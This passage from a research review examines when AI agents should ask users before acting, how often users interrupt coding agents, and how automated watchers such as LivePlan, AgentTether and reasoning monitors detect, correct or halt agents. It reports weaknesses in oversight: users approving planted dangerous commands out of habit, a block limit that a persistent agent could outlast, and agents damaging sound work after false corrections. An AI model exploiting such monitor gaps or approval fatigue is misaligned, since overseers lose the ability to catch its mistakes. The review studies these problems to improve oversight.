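An agent can make some interruptions unnecessary by asking for clarification first, but the two large studies disagree about how often Claude Code does this. Anthropic found that Claude asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and do not resolve it.

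| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Interactive Claude Code use, late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code use in public projects, January to September 2026 |
| Interruptions by the user | 5% to 9% of turns, depending on experience | 4.5% of turns |
| Clarifying questions from the agent | More frequent than interruptions | About 3% of turns |

SWE-chat and Anthropic may be counting different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarifying question is a call to a special tool in Claude Code, which pauses the work and offers the user a set of answers. If its count includes only those calls, it misses any question that Claude writes as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic's broad list of reasons why Claude stops includes offering a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gathering test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and requesting passwords or access (12%).

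The two sets of logs also cover different work. In SWE-chat, agents asked a question in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted it explained or tested, so a different mix of tasks could change the average a lot. Claude also changed between the two periods. According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, the company tries to teach Claude when to ask by putting it in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. This is an aim, and it doesn't show how often the finished product asks. To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to apply the same definition to both sets of logs.

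Neither rate measures whether the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop in the wrong places. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misread requests to a gap in the developer's instructions, so there is some room for agents to ask more questions about such gaps.

### Errors nobody noticed, and other blind spots

Logs of user objections don't capture the problems users miss. To test what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, so a log of these sessions would show many approvals with no sign of a problem. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have cared less about the consequences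 because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing such requests with its automated check.

SWE-chat similarly suggests that a steady rate of pushback doesn't mean people are catching a steady share of the problems. Users pushed back at about the same rate whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or none of it. But code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, according to an automatic scanner, compared with 0.12 where people wrote the code themselves. Users had already accepted the code containing these weaknesses. Not all of the scanner's findings are serious, and a single rule about build settings produced a third of them.

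SWE-chat omits failed sessions that users abandoned completely, because Entire publishes a session only when it leads to a commit, meaning a saved change to the project. This omission may matter most for beginners. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% among everyone else.

The rates also don't show how many interruptions were mistakes, because nobody can observe what the agent would have done if it hadn't been stopped. The agent in the README case might have been checking the installation instructions before rewriting them, in which case the user interrupted useful work. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, they often found that the user had ended the session before the agent could deliver anything. Such an interruption might have caused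 the failure or ended an attempt that would have failed anyway, and the rating is low in both cases.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns software. Programmers can run the agent's work, compare it with the previous version and usually restore what it broke, so correcting mistakes after the turn often takes little effort. Anthropic expects people in fields such as law, medicine and finance to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, because checking an agent's work there can take as much expertise as doing it. Studies of web browsing have begun to describe when people step in during other tasks, but there are no comparable logs of agents sending invitations or booking restaurants, where a mistake can reach other people before the turn ends.

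## When should the user step in or be asked?

An agent wastes the user's time if it asks about every step, but if it never asks, it will sometimes make a mistake that a question would have prevented. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that software should act, or ask, only when the expected benefit to the user outweighs the disruption.

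Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that examined the email a user had open and offered to bring up the calendar or fill in an appointment. From the wording of the email, it estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. LookOut could then act or do nothing, and either choice could turn out to be right or wrong. Horvitz gives each of these four outcomes a value and weights it by its probability:

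expected value of acting = p × (value of help the user wants) + (1 − p) × (value of help the user doesn't want)

The sum for doing nothing has the same form, and LookOut should act when the sum for acting is higher. Suppose that opening the calendar saves four seconds when the user wants it and wastes one second when they don't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, acting is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%.

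That threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is focused on other work, so LookOut should be surer before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold is lower. Horvitz then adds the option of asking first. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking delays help that the user does want. LookOut therefore does nothing at low probabilities, asks at intermediate ones and acts at high ones.

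### When is a question worth asking?

An agent partway through a task already has a request to carry out, so its choice is usually between taking the next step and asking about it first. A simplified version of Horvitz's comparison covers this case. It needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the step is wrong (in LookOut, p was the chance that acting was right)
- d, the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked
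- L, the loss that they avoid by catching it
- c, the cost of asking

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the interruption always adds a loss of c, and the user still misses the mistake with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by p × d × L − c, so the agent should ask if p × d × L is greater than c.

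An agent should ask the user about a step when asking saves more time on average than the question takes. Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would lose 40 minutes, the user would notice it 60% of the time if asked, and the question takes one minute. Asking saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance of a mistake is only 1%, asking saves 0.24 minutes and the agent should carry on. The break-even chance of a mistake is c ÷ (d × L), or about 4% here, where c is the time the question takes, d is the chance that the user notices the mistake, and L is the time the mistake would lose.

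The same calculation gives different results for different steps of the team dinner. The losses below are invented, and p, d and c have the same values as in the 5% case.

| Step | Loss if the event should be outdoors | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendars | None | 0 | No |
| Draft the invitation | 1 minute | 0.03 minutes | No |
| Email the team | 40 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Yes |
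| Book the restaurant | 10 minutes | 0.3 minutes | No |

Asking about the draft would not save the user time even if the agent were certain to be wrong, because fixing the draft takes no longer than answering the question. The booking doesn't justify a separate question either, but the agent can mention it when it asks about the email. One answer then covers both steps, and the expected saving rises to 1.5 minutes for the same minute of the user's attention.

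The loss should include other people's time. An email that takes two minutes from each of 20 colleagues wastes 40 minutes of their time, although the sender may lose only five. The burden of asking should include any delay that matters, since waiting for a user who is in a meeting may hold up the whole job. The rule also doesn't account for users sometimes refusing a step that was right.

The chance of a mistake, p, is the hardest quantity to estimate. The dinner agent had a clear request for an indoor event and no reason to doubt it, so it would have put p close to zero and sent the email. The possible loss is easier to judge, because an email to the whole team is hard to take back whatever it contains. A product can therefore require the agent to ask the user before such actions, even when the agent is confident.

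A user who spots something odd while reading along doesn't need d. They can compare p × L with the harm of interrupting an agent that may be right. At 1:15, the organiser knows that the event should be outdoors, so p is 1 and they should interrupt before the booking. When they are less sure, the decision depends mostly on what the agent is about to do. If it is about to read another file, they can wait and see, but if it is about to send something, they should stop it and check.

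### How much attention does an alert take?

Asking a user a question takes more of their time than the seconds needed to read it and press a button. If they were doing other work, they also need time to remember where they were, which researchers call the resumption lag.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving simple puzzles. Those who had a moment to prepare resumed faster, but changing the visual cues during the interruption made it harder to resume. This suggests that an agent should raise a question quietly at the edge of the screen, rather than in a window that covers the work, so the user can finish a sentence first and still see what they were doing.

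Field data on programmers show much longer delays. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, starting a new session whenever someone had been inactive for at least 15 minutes. The programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions with any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. The recordings don't show why the programmers had stopped, which could have been for lunch, or whether they spent the time before the first edit remembering or debugging. Half an hour is therefore not a reasonable estimate of the time a user loses by answering an agent's question.

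*Breaking the Flow*, an experiment by Ma, Huang and Leach, comes closer to that situation. In it, 20 students wrote, explained and reviewed code while messages popped up on the screen. When a message appeared to come from the researcher in charge, students took about 165 seconds longer on a problem that required them to understand code. Adverts and survey reminders had no significant effect on those problems. The 165 seconds probably include reading and answering the message, since the researchers mention subtracting only the time for in-person interruptions. The delay was also largest on the easiest problem and indistinguishable from zero on the hardest, so it would be unwise to treat 165 seconds as a precise estimate of the delay an interruption causes.

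People still quote precise recovery times for interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), a position paper from Google Labs, gives 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. It cites "Meyer et al., 2024" for these figures, but the study in its reference list is the one by Ma and colleagues, which contains neither range. The lower range matches a figure in *Programmer Interrupted*, a blog post drawing on 10,000 programming sessions, but that figure is the time programmers take to start editing code after they resume work, and it is not specific to bug fixes. ShiftMag's *Do not Interrupt Developers, Study Says* also attributes the 10 to 15 minutes to Ma and colleagues, and adds 30 to 45 minutes for recovering the full context.

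Another figure in Bui and Evangelopoulos can be traced to its source, *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 4,910 tasks recorded by 17 developers. It measured disruption by how long a task stayed suspended and how many further interruptions came on top of the first. Switching tasks by choice was more disruptive than an interruption from outside, although most of the 132 developers surveyed believed the opposite. People may choose to leave tasks that were already going badly, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that removing alerts saves attention. A user who keeps opening a window to see whether the agent has finished is interrupting themselves, and this may be more disruptive than one well-timed alert.

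### Which moment is the right one?

A person has less to remember just after completing a subtask. Parnin and Rugaber cite earlier research for this and suggest it as one reason the programmers in their data seldom went straight back to the code they had last edited, but they did not test that explanation. Waiting for such a breakpoint before interrupting the user is plausible, but the evidence for it here is thin and comes from programmers.

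The agent's breakpoints differ from the user's. Between steps is a good time for the agent to receive a message, but the user may be halfway through writing a paragraph then. The agent can hold the email, show a small marker and look up venues, then wait until the user pauses before asking for an answer.

Ma and colleagues describe four established ways to time an interruption, all of which could work for an agent. The agent can demand an immediate answer, let the user choose when to respond, ask at fixed intervals, or leave the timing to software that judges how busy the user is. Letting the user choose is a good default when the agent has other work to do. An immediate demand makes sense only if something will go wrong without an answer, such as a reservation that is about to expire.

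LookOut timed its offers automatically. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before opening the calendar, found that they took longer over longer emails, and had LookOut wait longer before making an offer when the email was longer. If a user ignored its question, LookOut displayed an apology and withdrew the question. An agent can also withdraw an optional suggestion, but it must not treat silence as permission to send the invitation.

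The subject of the question also matters. In the diary study in *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023), engineers stayed absorbed in their work when an interruption was quick or easy to deal with. Long interruptions and ones about unrelated matters were more likely to break their concentration. Someone supervising several agents should therefore find it easier to answer an agent working on their current project than one working on a different project.

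Coding products don't appear to make these calculations. Bui and Evangelopoulos compared the public documentation of five of them and found none that described estimating how disruptive an interruption would be or deliberately choosing to stay silent. The products may do more than their documentation describes.

### Can a model learn when people want to step in?

A designer could train a model on occasions when people intervened, instead of estimating each quantity by hand. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset collected for this purpose, CowCorpus. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with CowPilot, the browser system that lets a person pause the agent and take over. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight under a set price, and participants chose the rest.

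The study produced 400 task records with more than 4,200 actions. The paper attributes 2,748 of these to the agent and 1,476 to people, but its averages per task imply only about 500 human actions, so the two counts may use different definitions. Participants were in their twenties, could attempt a task up to three times, and decided which attempt to submit. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

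People intervened for three main reasons. They corrected errors, such as a wrong click or a loop the agent couldn't escape. They also stepped in when the agent did something that clashed with a preference, sometimes one they hadn't mentioned. Several, for instance, realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. Finally, they helped with parts of web pages that the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus. Predicting interventions therefore requires predicting more than the agent's mistakes.

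Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they stepped in and whether they handed control back.

| Pattern | How often people intervened | When | Did they hand control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually not |
| Hands-on | Often, doing much of the work | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | No clear pattern | Seldom relevant |
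| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently |

The researchers set the sorting program to find four groups among only 20 people. The patterns are a useful description of these participants, but a larger study might find three or six groups.

A model had to predict whether the person would intervene at a given step, based on a screenshot, the structure of the page, the history so far and the agent's proposed action. Guo and colleagues trained two models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 others. They left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to learn from.

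The paper reports that training raised step accuracy, the share of steps predicted correctly, by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and LLaVA from 18.3% to 81.7%. But people intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" would also score 85.3%. The counts below follow from the rates in the paper.

| Predictor | Step accuracy | Interventions found, out of 37 | Needless questions |
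|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Asks at every step | 14.7% | 37 | 214 |
| Gemma before training | 23.9% | 34 | 188 |
| Gemma after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |

Before training, Gemma requested user input at almost every step. Training mainly reduced these requests, to 16, so Gemma missed 29 steps where the user intervened. But half of the 16 requests came at steps where the user did intervene, compared with about one in seven if it had requested input at every step.

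The paper's second measure, the Perfect Timing Score, runs from 0 to 1. It rewards a question at exactly the right step and deducts for false alarms before it, with larger deductions for earlier ones. Never asking scores 0 and always asking scores 0.151. Trained Gemma reached 0.303, barely ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.293. Training improved Gemma's score, but by much less than the remaining gap to a perfect score.

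Guo and colleagues also put trained models into a working browser agent, PlowPilot, that asked the user only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, four from the original group and 12 newcomers. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. Guo and colleagues call this an increase in usefulness, but the figure averages six questions, which also covered effort, control and whether the agent matched the person's preferences. The average rating for whether the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

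No control group used the old system at the same time, and the newcomers had never used it. The four who came back had volunteered for a second round, so they may have liked the system more than the 16 who didn't return. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from asking less often rather than at better moments. Comparing PlowPilot with an agent that asked equally often at random steps would separate these two explanations.

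### Ask every time, ask sometimes or let the user watch?

When an agent waits for approval before every action, the user can't step in too late, and nobody has to predict which step will go wrong. This approach suits short jobs in which nearly every step matters, such as moving money between accounts, and it lets a beginner learn what the agent does.

Asking the user works only while they keep reading the requests. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the refusal rate had fallen to about 5% by late in a session. If d falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the question about the email saves an average of six seconds but still takes a minute if the user considers it properly. Someone who approves by habit spends only a second on it, but then the question provides almost no protection. Each needless request may also make the user less careful with the next one. The rule leaves this out because it treats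 every question separately.

Asking only at consequential or uncertain steps is meant to keep d high. The trade-off depends on how well the product picks those steps, and the CowCorpus results allow a rough comparison. Suppose each intervention marks a mistake, the user notices 60% of the mistakes they are asked about, and all questions are equally disruptive. Asking at all 251 steps is then better than asking trained Gemma's 16 questions only if a mistake is more than about 13 times as bad as a question. If constant asking halves the user's chance of noticing a mistake, the threshold rises to about 37 times. Selective asking is clearly better for an ordinary web search, but it might not be for an email to the whole team, because Gemma doesn't ask at so many of the steps where users intervened.

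This is why a selective policy shouldn't rely on predictions alone. A fixed list of consequential actions (sending, paying, deleting, publishing) catches cases where the agent is confidently wrong, while predictions can add questions when the user's preferences are unclear. The list will be imperfect too, because it covers deleting a temporary file, which is harmless, but leaves out changing a setting on a shared server, which may cause harm.

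If the agent runs while the user watches, it doesn't have to pause for approval, and nobody has to choose which steps it should pause at. The user can also notice that the original request was wrong, as the organiser did. Experienced Claude Code users, who interrupted more often and also used automatic approval more often, seem to prefer working this way. It works well when the turn lasts under a minute and the user can undo the result.

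The agent keeps working when the user looks away, and people working without Sidecar left the agent's tab during almost half of their waits. If the organiser looks away half the time, their chance of catching the mistake before the email goes out falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at best, and the expected saving from 1.2 minutes to 0.6. Watching also takes up the whole turn, which is about two minutes for the dinner but an hour for an hour-long task, even if only one action in that hour is worth checking. Guo and colleagues found that monitoring each step slowed people down, and their participants were unsure whether CowPilot saved any time.

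The most sensible default combines these policies. The agent should take easily undone steps without asking, and wait for approval before the few that are hard to undo. The user can watch if they want to, but nothing serious should depend on their watching. Software can also help monitor the agent. Requiring approval for every action is still useful for new users and for jobs where nearly every step is consequential.

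### How does the user's role change the right moment?

So far, the user has mostly been someone who hands over a task and checks on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five roles for the user, each giving the agent more freedom than the last. The table applies these roles to the dinner.

| User's role | Who does what | When the user has a say | In the dinner example |
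|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Throughout | The organiser picks the date and asks for a draft |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over | During planning, and whenever either gets stuck | The organiser reserves a picnic ground while the agent writes the invitation |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Before choices that depend on the user's knowledge or taste | The agent asks what kind of event the team would enjoy |
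| Approver | The agent makes the choices, and asks when blocked or before consequential actions | Just before the action | The agent shows the finished invitation and asks whether to send it |
| Observer | The agent does everything | Never, apart from an emergency stop | The organiser finds the email in the log |

Whether an agent treats the user as a consultant or an approver matters most for timing. In the essay's example of a research report, an agent consulting the user asks what the report needs to achieve, while one seeking approval picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The consultant's question comes earlier and is more open. If the agent asked the organiser what kind of event they want, they would probably think of the barbecue, and nothing would need redoing. If it showed them a finished invitation instead, they would have to notice one wrong word in a text that otherwise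 looks fine. The open question takes more effort to answer, so it belongs near the start, where one answer can shape many steps.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who approve an agent's actions, and how the agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. It suggests that users specify some of those actions before the task begins. Users then make part of the decision when they are paying attention and not busy with something else.

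The essay treats autonomy as a choice by the designer, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user often, and a simple one can run alone if its task is narrow enough. The user's role can also change during a task. The organiser could be an observer while the agent reads calendars, a consultant on the kind of event and an approver for the email.

An observer has to make every decision before the agent starts, including whether to let it run at all. According to the essay, the risks of this arrangement may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except when the work is so complex that a user's input would introduce errors, or when the agent runs in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. Under the rule for asking, the agent wouldn't ask in either case, because d is close to zero in the first and L is small in the second.

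## Can software watch the agent on the user's behalf?

A second program can check each of an agent's steps as it happens, so the user doesn't have to. In tests on software repair and customer service, these programs helped agents finish more tasks. But they usually correct the agent directly, and researchers have hardly studied how this affects the user's understanding or control.

Most watchers share a basic design. The program receives the agent's latest reasoning, the tool call it proposes or the result that came back, and compares this with the request, a set of rules or the run so far. It then does nothing, alerts the user, corrects the agent or halts it. Suppose the dinner agent is about to email the whole company instead of the team:

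| Response | What happens | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The email goes out | |
| Alert | The user sees a warning and decides | The user loses some time and attention |
| Correct | The agent receives a message telling it to check the recipients | The agent may change a list that was right |
| Halt | The turn ends before the email goes out | The user has to restart sound work |

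Sidecar, which picks out an agent's decisions, is also a second model reading along, but only the user can act on its notes.

In the dinner example, the original mistake was in the request, so a watcher that compares the agent's work with the request would not have caught it.

### LivePlan: rules raise the alarm, and a stronger model advises

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a system that watches agents as they repair software. These agents should find the fault, reproduce it, write a fix and test it. LivePlan checks their progress with fixed rules and calls a stronger language model for advice only when a rule detects trouble. It separates detection from advice because a model asked for corrective advice tends to find something to correct, even in a run that is going well.

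LivePlan works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a step, and LivePlan examines it before the harness runs it.
2. LivePlan works out which phase of the repair the step belongs to and adds it to a record of the run.
3. The rules search that record for ten kinds of trouble. One is stagnation, which means seven consecutive steps in the same phase.
4. If a rule fires, the stronger model reads the task, the recent steps and any earlier advice, then recommends what to do next. If it has already advised the agent within the last five steps, LivePlan sends a stock message instead.
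5. If the agent is skipping a phase or going round in circles, LivePlan blocks the proposed step and the agent has to choose again. For stagnation or a single repeated action, it lets the step run and adds the advice afterwards.
6. After five consecutive blocks, LivePlan lets the next step run anyway, so that it can't stall the agent indefinitely.

The threshold of seven comes from runs without a watcher. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.61 when it failed. These averages are close, so stagnation is only weak evidence of trouble, and it makes sense to advise the agent without blocking it. The limit of five blocks is reasonable when the worst outcome is a bad fix that someone can reject. It would be a poor safeguard for an email to the whole company, because an agent that kept trying would eventually send it.

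Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software problems. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Second attempt with a new plan based on the first | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| LivePlan's rules with stock messages only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
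| Stronger model checks every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

The strongest of the three agents gained the least, and all three are well behind the best current models. LivePlan added about eight cents to the average cost of a task across this benchmark and an easier one.

LivePlan did better than the regular checks mainly because it disrupted fewer runs that were going well. With regular checks, the three agents together solved 99 tasks that they had failed on their own, but failed 44 that they had solved. With LivePlan, they gained 92 and lost only 11. Some of these changes are due to chance, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

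### What do the rules miss?

An agent can work in an orderly way and still produce the wrong fix. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran LivePlan on 300 tasks from another benchmark, and the agent failed 152 of them. In 35 of those failures, no rule fired. The agent had edited the wrong part of the program, written faulty logic or repaired only some of the problem, but its pattern of actions did not look unusual.

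Their main comparison also reversed part of Liu and colleagues' result. With an agent that typed free-form commands, LivePlan raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but a model that checked every five steps raised it to 34%. With an agent that used 11 clearly defined tools, the success rate was 35% with LivePlan and 31% with the regular checks. The researchers suggest that free-form commands are harder to match to rules.

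Their own watcher, Cadence, uses a language model to read the agent's work at intervals. It either adds advice, or discards the proposed step and makes the agent try again. After mild advice it waits longer before the next check, and after discarding a step it returns to checking every five steps. Cadence reached 42% with the first agent and 40% with the second, although its lead over LivePlan with the second agent could be due to chance.

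The flexible timing contributed little to the first agent's success rate. A version that checked every five steps but could still discard steps scored 42.0%, compared with 42.3% for the full system. The regular checks that scored 34% could only give advice, so the ability to discard a bad step before it ran probably mattered more. Flexible timing did reduce the text the models processed by about 15%.

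Another option is to intervene at a fixed point, whether or not anything looks wrong. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stops the agent once, just before its first edit to the program's source code. A separate model then reads what the agent has learned and writes a repair plan. This approach solved 3.2 percentage points more tasks than LivePlan on one benchmark and 3.7 more on another, at a similar cost for advice.

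### AgentTether: checking a second attempt

AgentTether is meant for agents that have already failed a task. It looks for the decision that caused the failure and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. It then watches that attempt, because agents tend to drift away from guidance they received at the start. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and banks.

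AgentTether steps in after a tool returns a result but before the agent receives it, and after the agent writes a text response but before the system accepts it. Each time, it goes through three stages.

**Check.** AgentTether looks for repeated calls, missing corrective actions, unexpected destructive actions and a gradual departure from the task. To measure that departure, it scores how far each action differs in meaning from the task and its guidance. It averages recent scores so that one odd step doesn't trigger a correction. With the weight of 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues use, such an average works like this:

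new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous average

Suppose the average is 0.20 and the next action scores 0.80. The average rises to 0.38, which is below the usual threshold of 0.50. If the following action also scores 0.80, the average reaches 0.51 and AgentTether checks whether a correction is needed. The threshold for a destructive action is only 0.35, so a single odd step could trigger a check.

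AgentTether decides to intervene only if it has specific evidence of a problem, and it chooses the least disruptive response. It leaves some time between interventions and stops once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

**Inject.** AgentTether's lightest correction is a note attached to a tool's result, which the agent reads before its next step. If the agent is about to finish too early or give a response that strays from the task, AgentTether can instead insert a message in the user's role and make the agent continue working.

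Zhao and colleagues tried AgentTether on 123 tasks that an agent had failed, allowing up to three further attempts at each.

| Method | Tasks repaired, out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Try again with no guidance | 53 |
| Agent reflects on its own failure | 55 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis, without live corrections | 74 |
| AgentTether with live corrections | 85 |

Most of the improvement over simply retrying came from the diagnosis. Adding live corrections repaired 16 tasks that the diagnosis alone did not, but failed on five that the diagnosis alone repaired. The benefit was statistically significant only for banking, where tasks were long and often changed account records. AgentTether intervened about 11 times per task in the banking tasks where live corrections helped, and about 29 times in those where they hurt. Repeated warnings around a necessary action sometimes made the agent plan again when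 it should have gone ahead.

The benchmark identified the failed runs and reset each task for another attempt. But someone using an agent may not know that a run has failed, and may be unable to undo its changes.

### Checking each paragraph of reasoning

A monitor can also step in before the agent proposes any action. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's reasoning while the model is still producing it. Each time a blank line ends a paragraph, a second model reads that paragraph along with the original problem and the reasoning so far. It checks for nine kinds of error, including a missed condition, a false calculation and a loop. If it finds one, it quotes the faulty passage, explains the problem and sends a signal that halts the first model.

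The monitor's instructions are to ignore tentative ideas. A model can write "maybe the meeting is on Thursday" before it checks the date, and halting it there would prevent the check.

The best version of the monitor found the paragraph containing the first error in 87% of 450 flawed examples. It wrongly flagged only 1% of 193 correct examples, while an older method flagged 84%. But when the model had missed an explicit condition in the problem, the monitor located the error only 42% of the time, which is a serious weakness for users who carefully specify what the agent must do. The test used question-and-answer problems, and many of the errors were deliberately provoked, so results may differ on an agent's ordinary work.

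The monitor depends on paragraph breaks to divide up the model's output. In one example, a model repeated itself without leaving a blank line, so the monitor received the whole loop as one paragraph, too late to save any time. Limiting the length of each piece would avoid this.

Some software can react within a sentence. The detector in Wang, Liu and colleagues' *ROM* (2026) reads a model's internal calculations after every token and estimates whether the model has already solved the problem. If so, the software cuts the reasoning back to the end of a sentence and prompts the model for its answer. This shortened responses by 28% to 77%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in 22 of 25 comparisons. The detector needs access to the model's internals, so someone using a model through an ordinary web service could not add it themselves.

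### Why can most alarms be false?

An accurate watcher can still raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong. A watcher that catches 90% of the errors raises 18 true alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 980 correct steps, it raises 49 false ones. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, point to real errors.

The table shows what would improve that share.

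| Watcher and agent | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Watcher catches every error | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Watcher flags only 1% of sound steps | 18 | About 10 | 65% |
| Agent gets 200 steps wrong instead of 20 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the last two errors. The last row also shows that a watcher's alarms become less reliable as the agent improves, so a watcher tuned on a weak agent may need retuning for a better one.

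An alert can be justified even if it has only a 27% chance of being right. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that answering takes a minute and the user notices 60% of mistakes when asked. Since only 2% of steps are wrong, asking about a random step is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose more than 83 minutes. For a flagged step, the threshold is about six minutes. If false alarms wear down the user's attention until they notice only 5% of mistakes, as late in Anthropic's test with planted commands, the threshold for a flagged step rises to 74 minutes.

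### What does a silent correction cost?

If the watcher corrects the agent directly, the user doesn't have to read 67 alerts, but 49 sound steps receive a correction they didn't need. Assuming that fixing an error helps as much as spoiling a sound step hurts, the corrections are worthwhile only if the watcher fixes more errors than it spoils sound steps. If it repairs 60% of the 18 real errors it catches, it must spoil fewer than 22% of the 49 sound steps it flags.

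Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this trade-off over whole tasks:

change in success rate = failure rate × share of failures rescued − success rate × share of successes spoiled

In a trial with simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time on its own. Corrections turned about 12% of its failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures, which raised its overall success rate by about 4.5 percentage points. At those rates, an agent that succeeded half the time on its own would lose 22 points.

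The researchers saw losses of that size when they used the same watcher on a question-answering benchmark, where one agent's success rate fell from 64% to below 40%. The watcher was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But how the agent responded to corrections mattered more than how accurately the watcher predicted failure.

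Agents can also act on a false correction even when they have evidence that their work is sound. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested 14 models by falsely telling agents that their finished work had caused a problem. The worst-affected model damaged its work in 60% of runs.

Specific corrections may reduce this harm. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic that blocked doubtful tool calls had a false-block rate of 9.4% when its feedback was generic and 2.9% when it was specific. If the dinner agent is told only "you have made a mistake", it might change the invitation at random. "Check whether this list includes people outside the team" gives it something to verify.

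### Should a watcher alert, correct or halt?

The best response depends on how reliable the alarm is and what the agent is about to do. A silent correction suits a problem that the agent can check and easily undo, such as a wrong file path or a command that keeps failing. The correction should give the agent a reason to check its work and let it continue if the work is sound.

An alert is better when the right action depends on what the user wants. The organiser may be the only person who knows whether a colleague from another team should come to the dinner. The alert should show the list of recipients and the watcher's reason for doubting it, so the user can decide without reading the whole log. If the agent is about to send the invitation, it should wait for the user's answer first.

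Halting the agent requires a lower false-alarm rate than any other intervention. If each step had a 5% chance of a false alarm that halted the agent, a flawless 50-step run would have only about an 8% chance of finishing, assuming the alarms are independent. A watcher should therefore halt a turn only for a clear loop or an action that could do serious harm. For most other suspected problems, it can hold back one action while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on that action.

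### Are users better informed or more in control?

The studies of LivePlan, AgentTether, Cadence and PAUSE measured how many benchmark tasks the agents completed. None tested whether a person could follow what the watcher had changed, notice a bad correction or overrule it.

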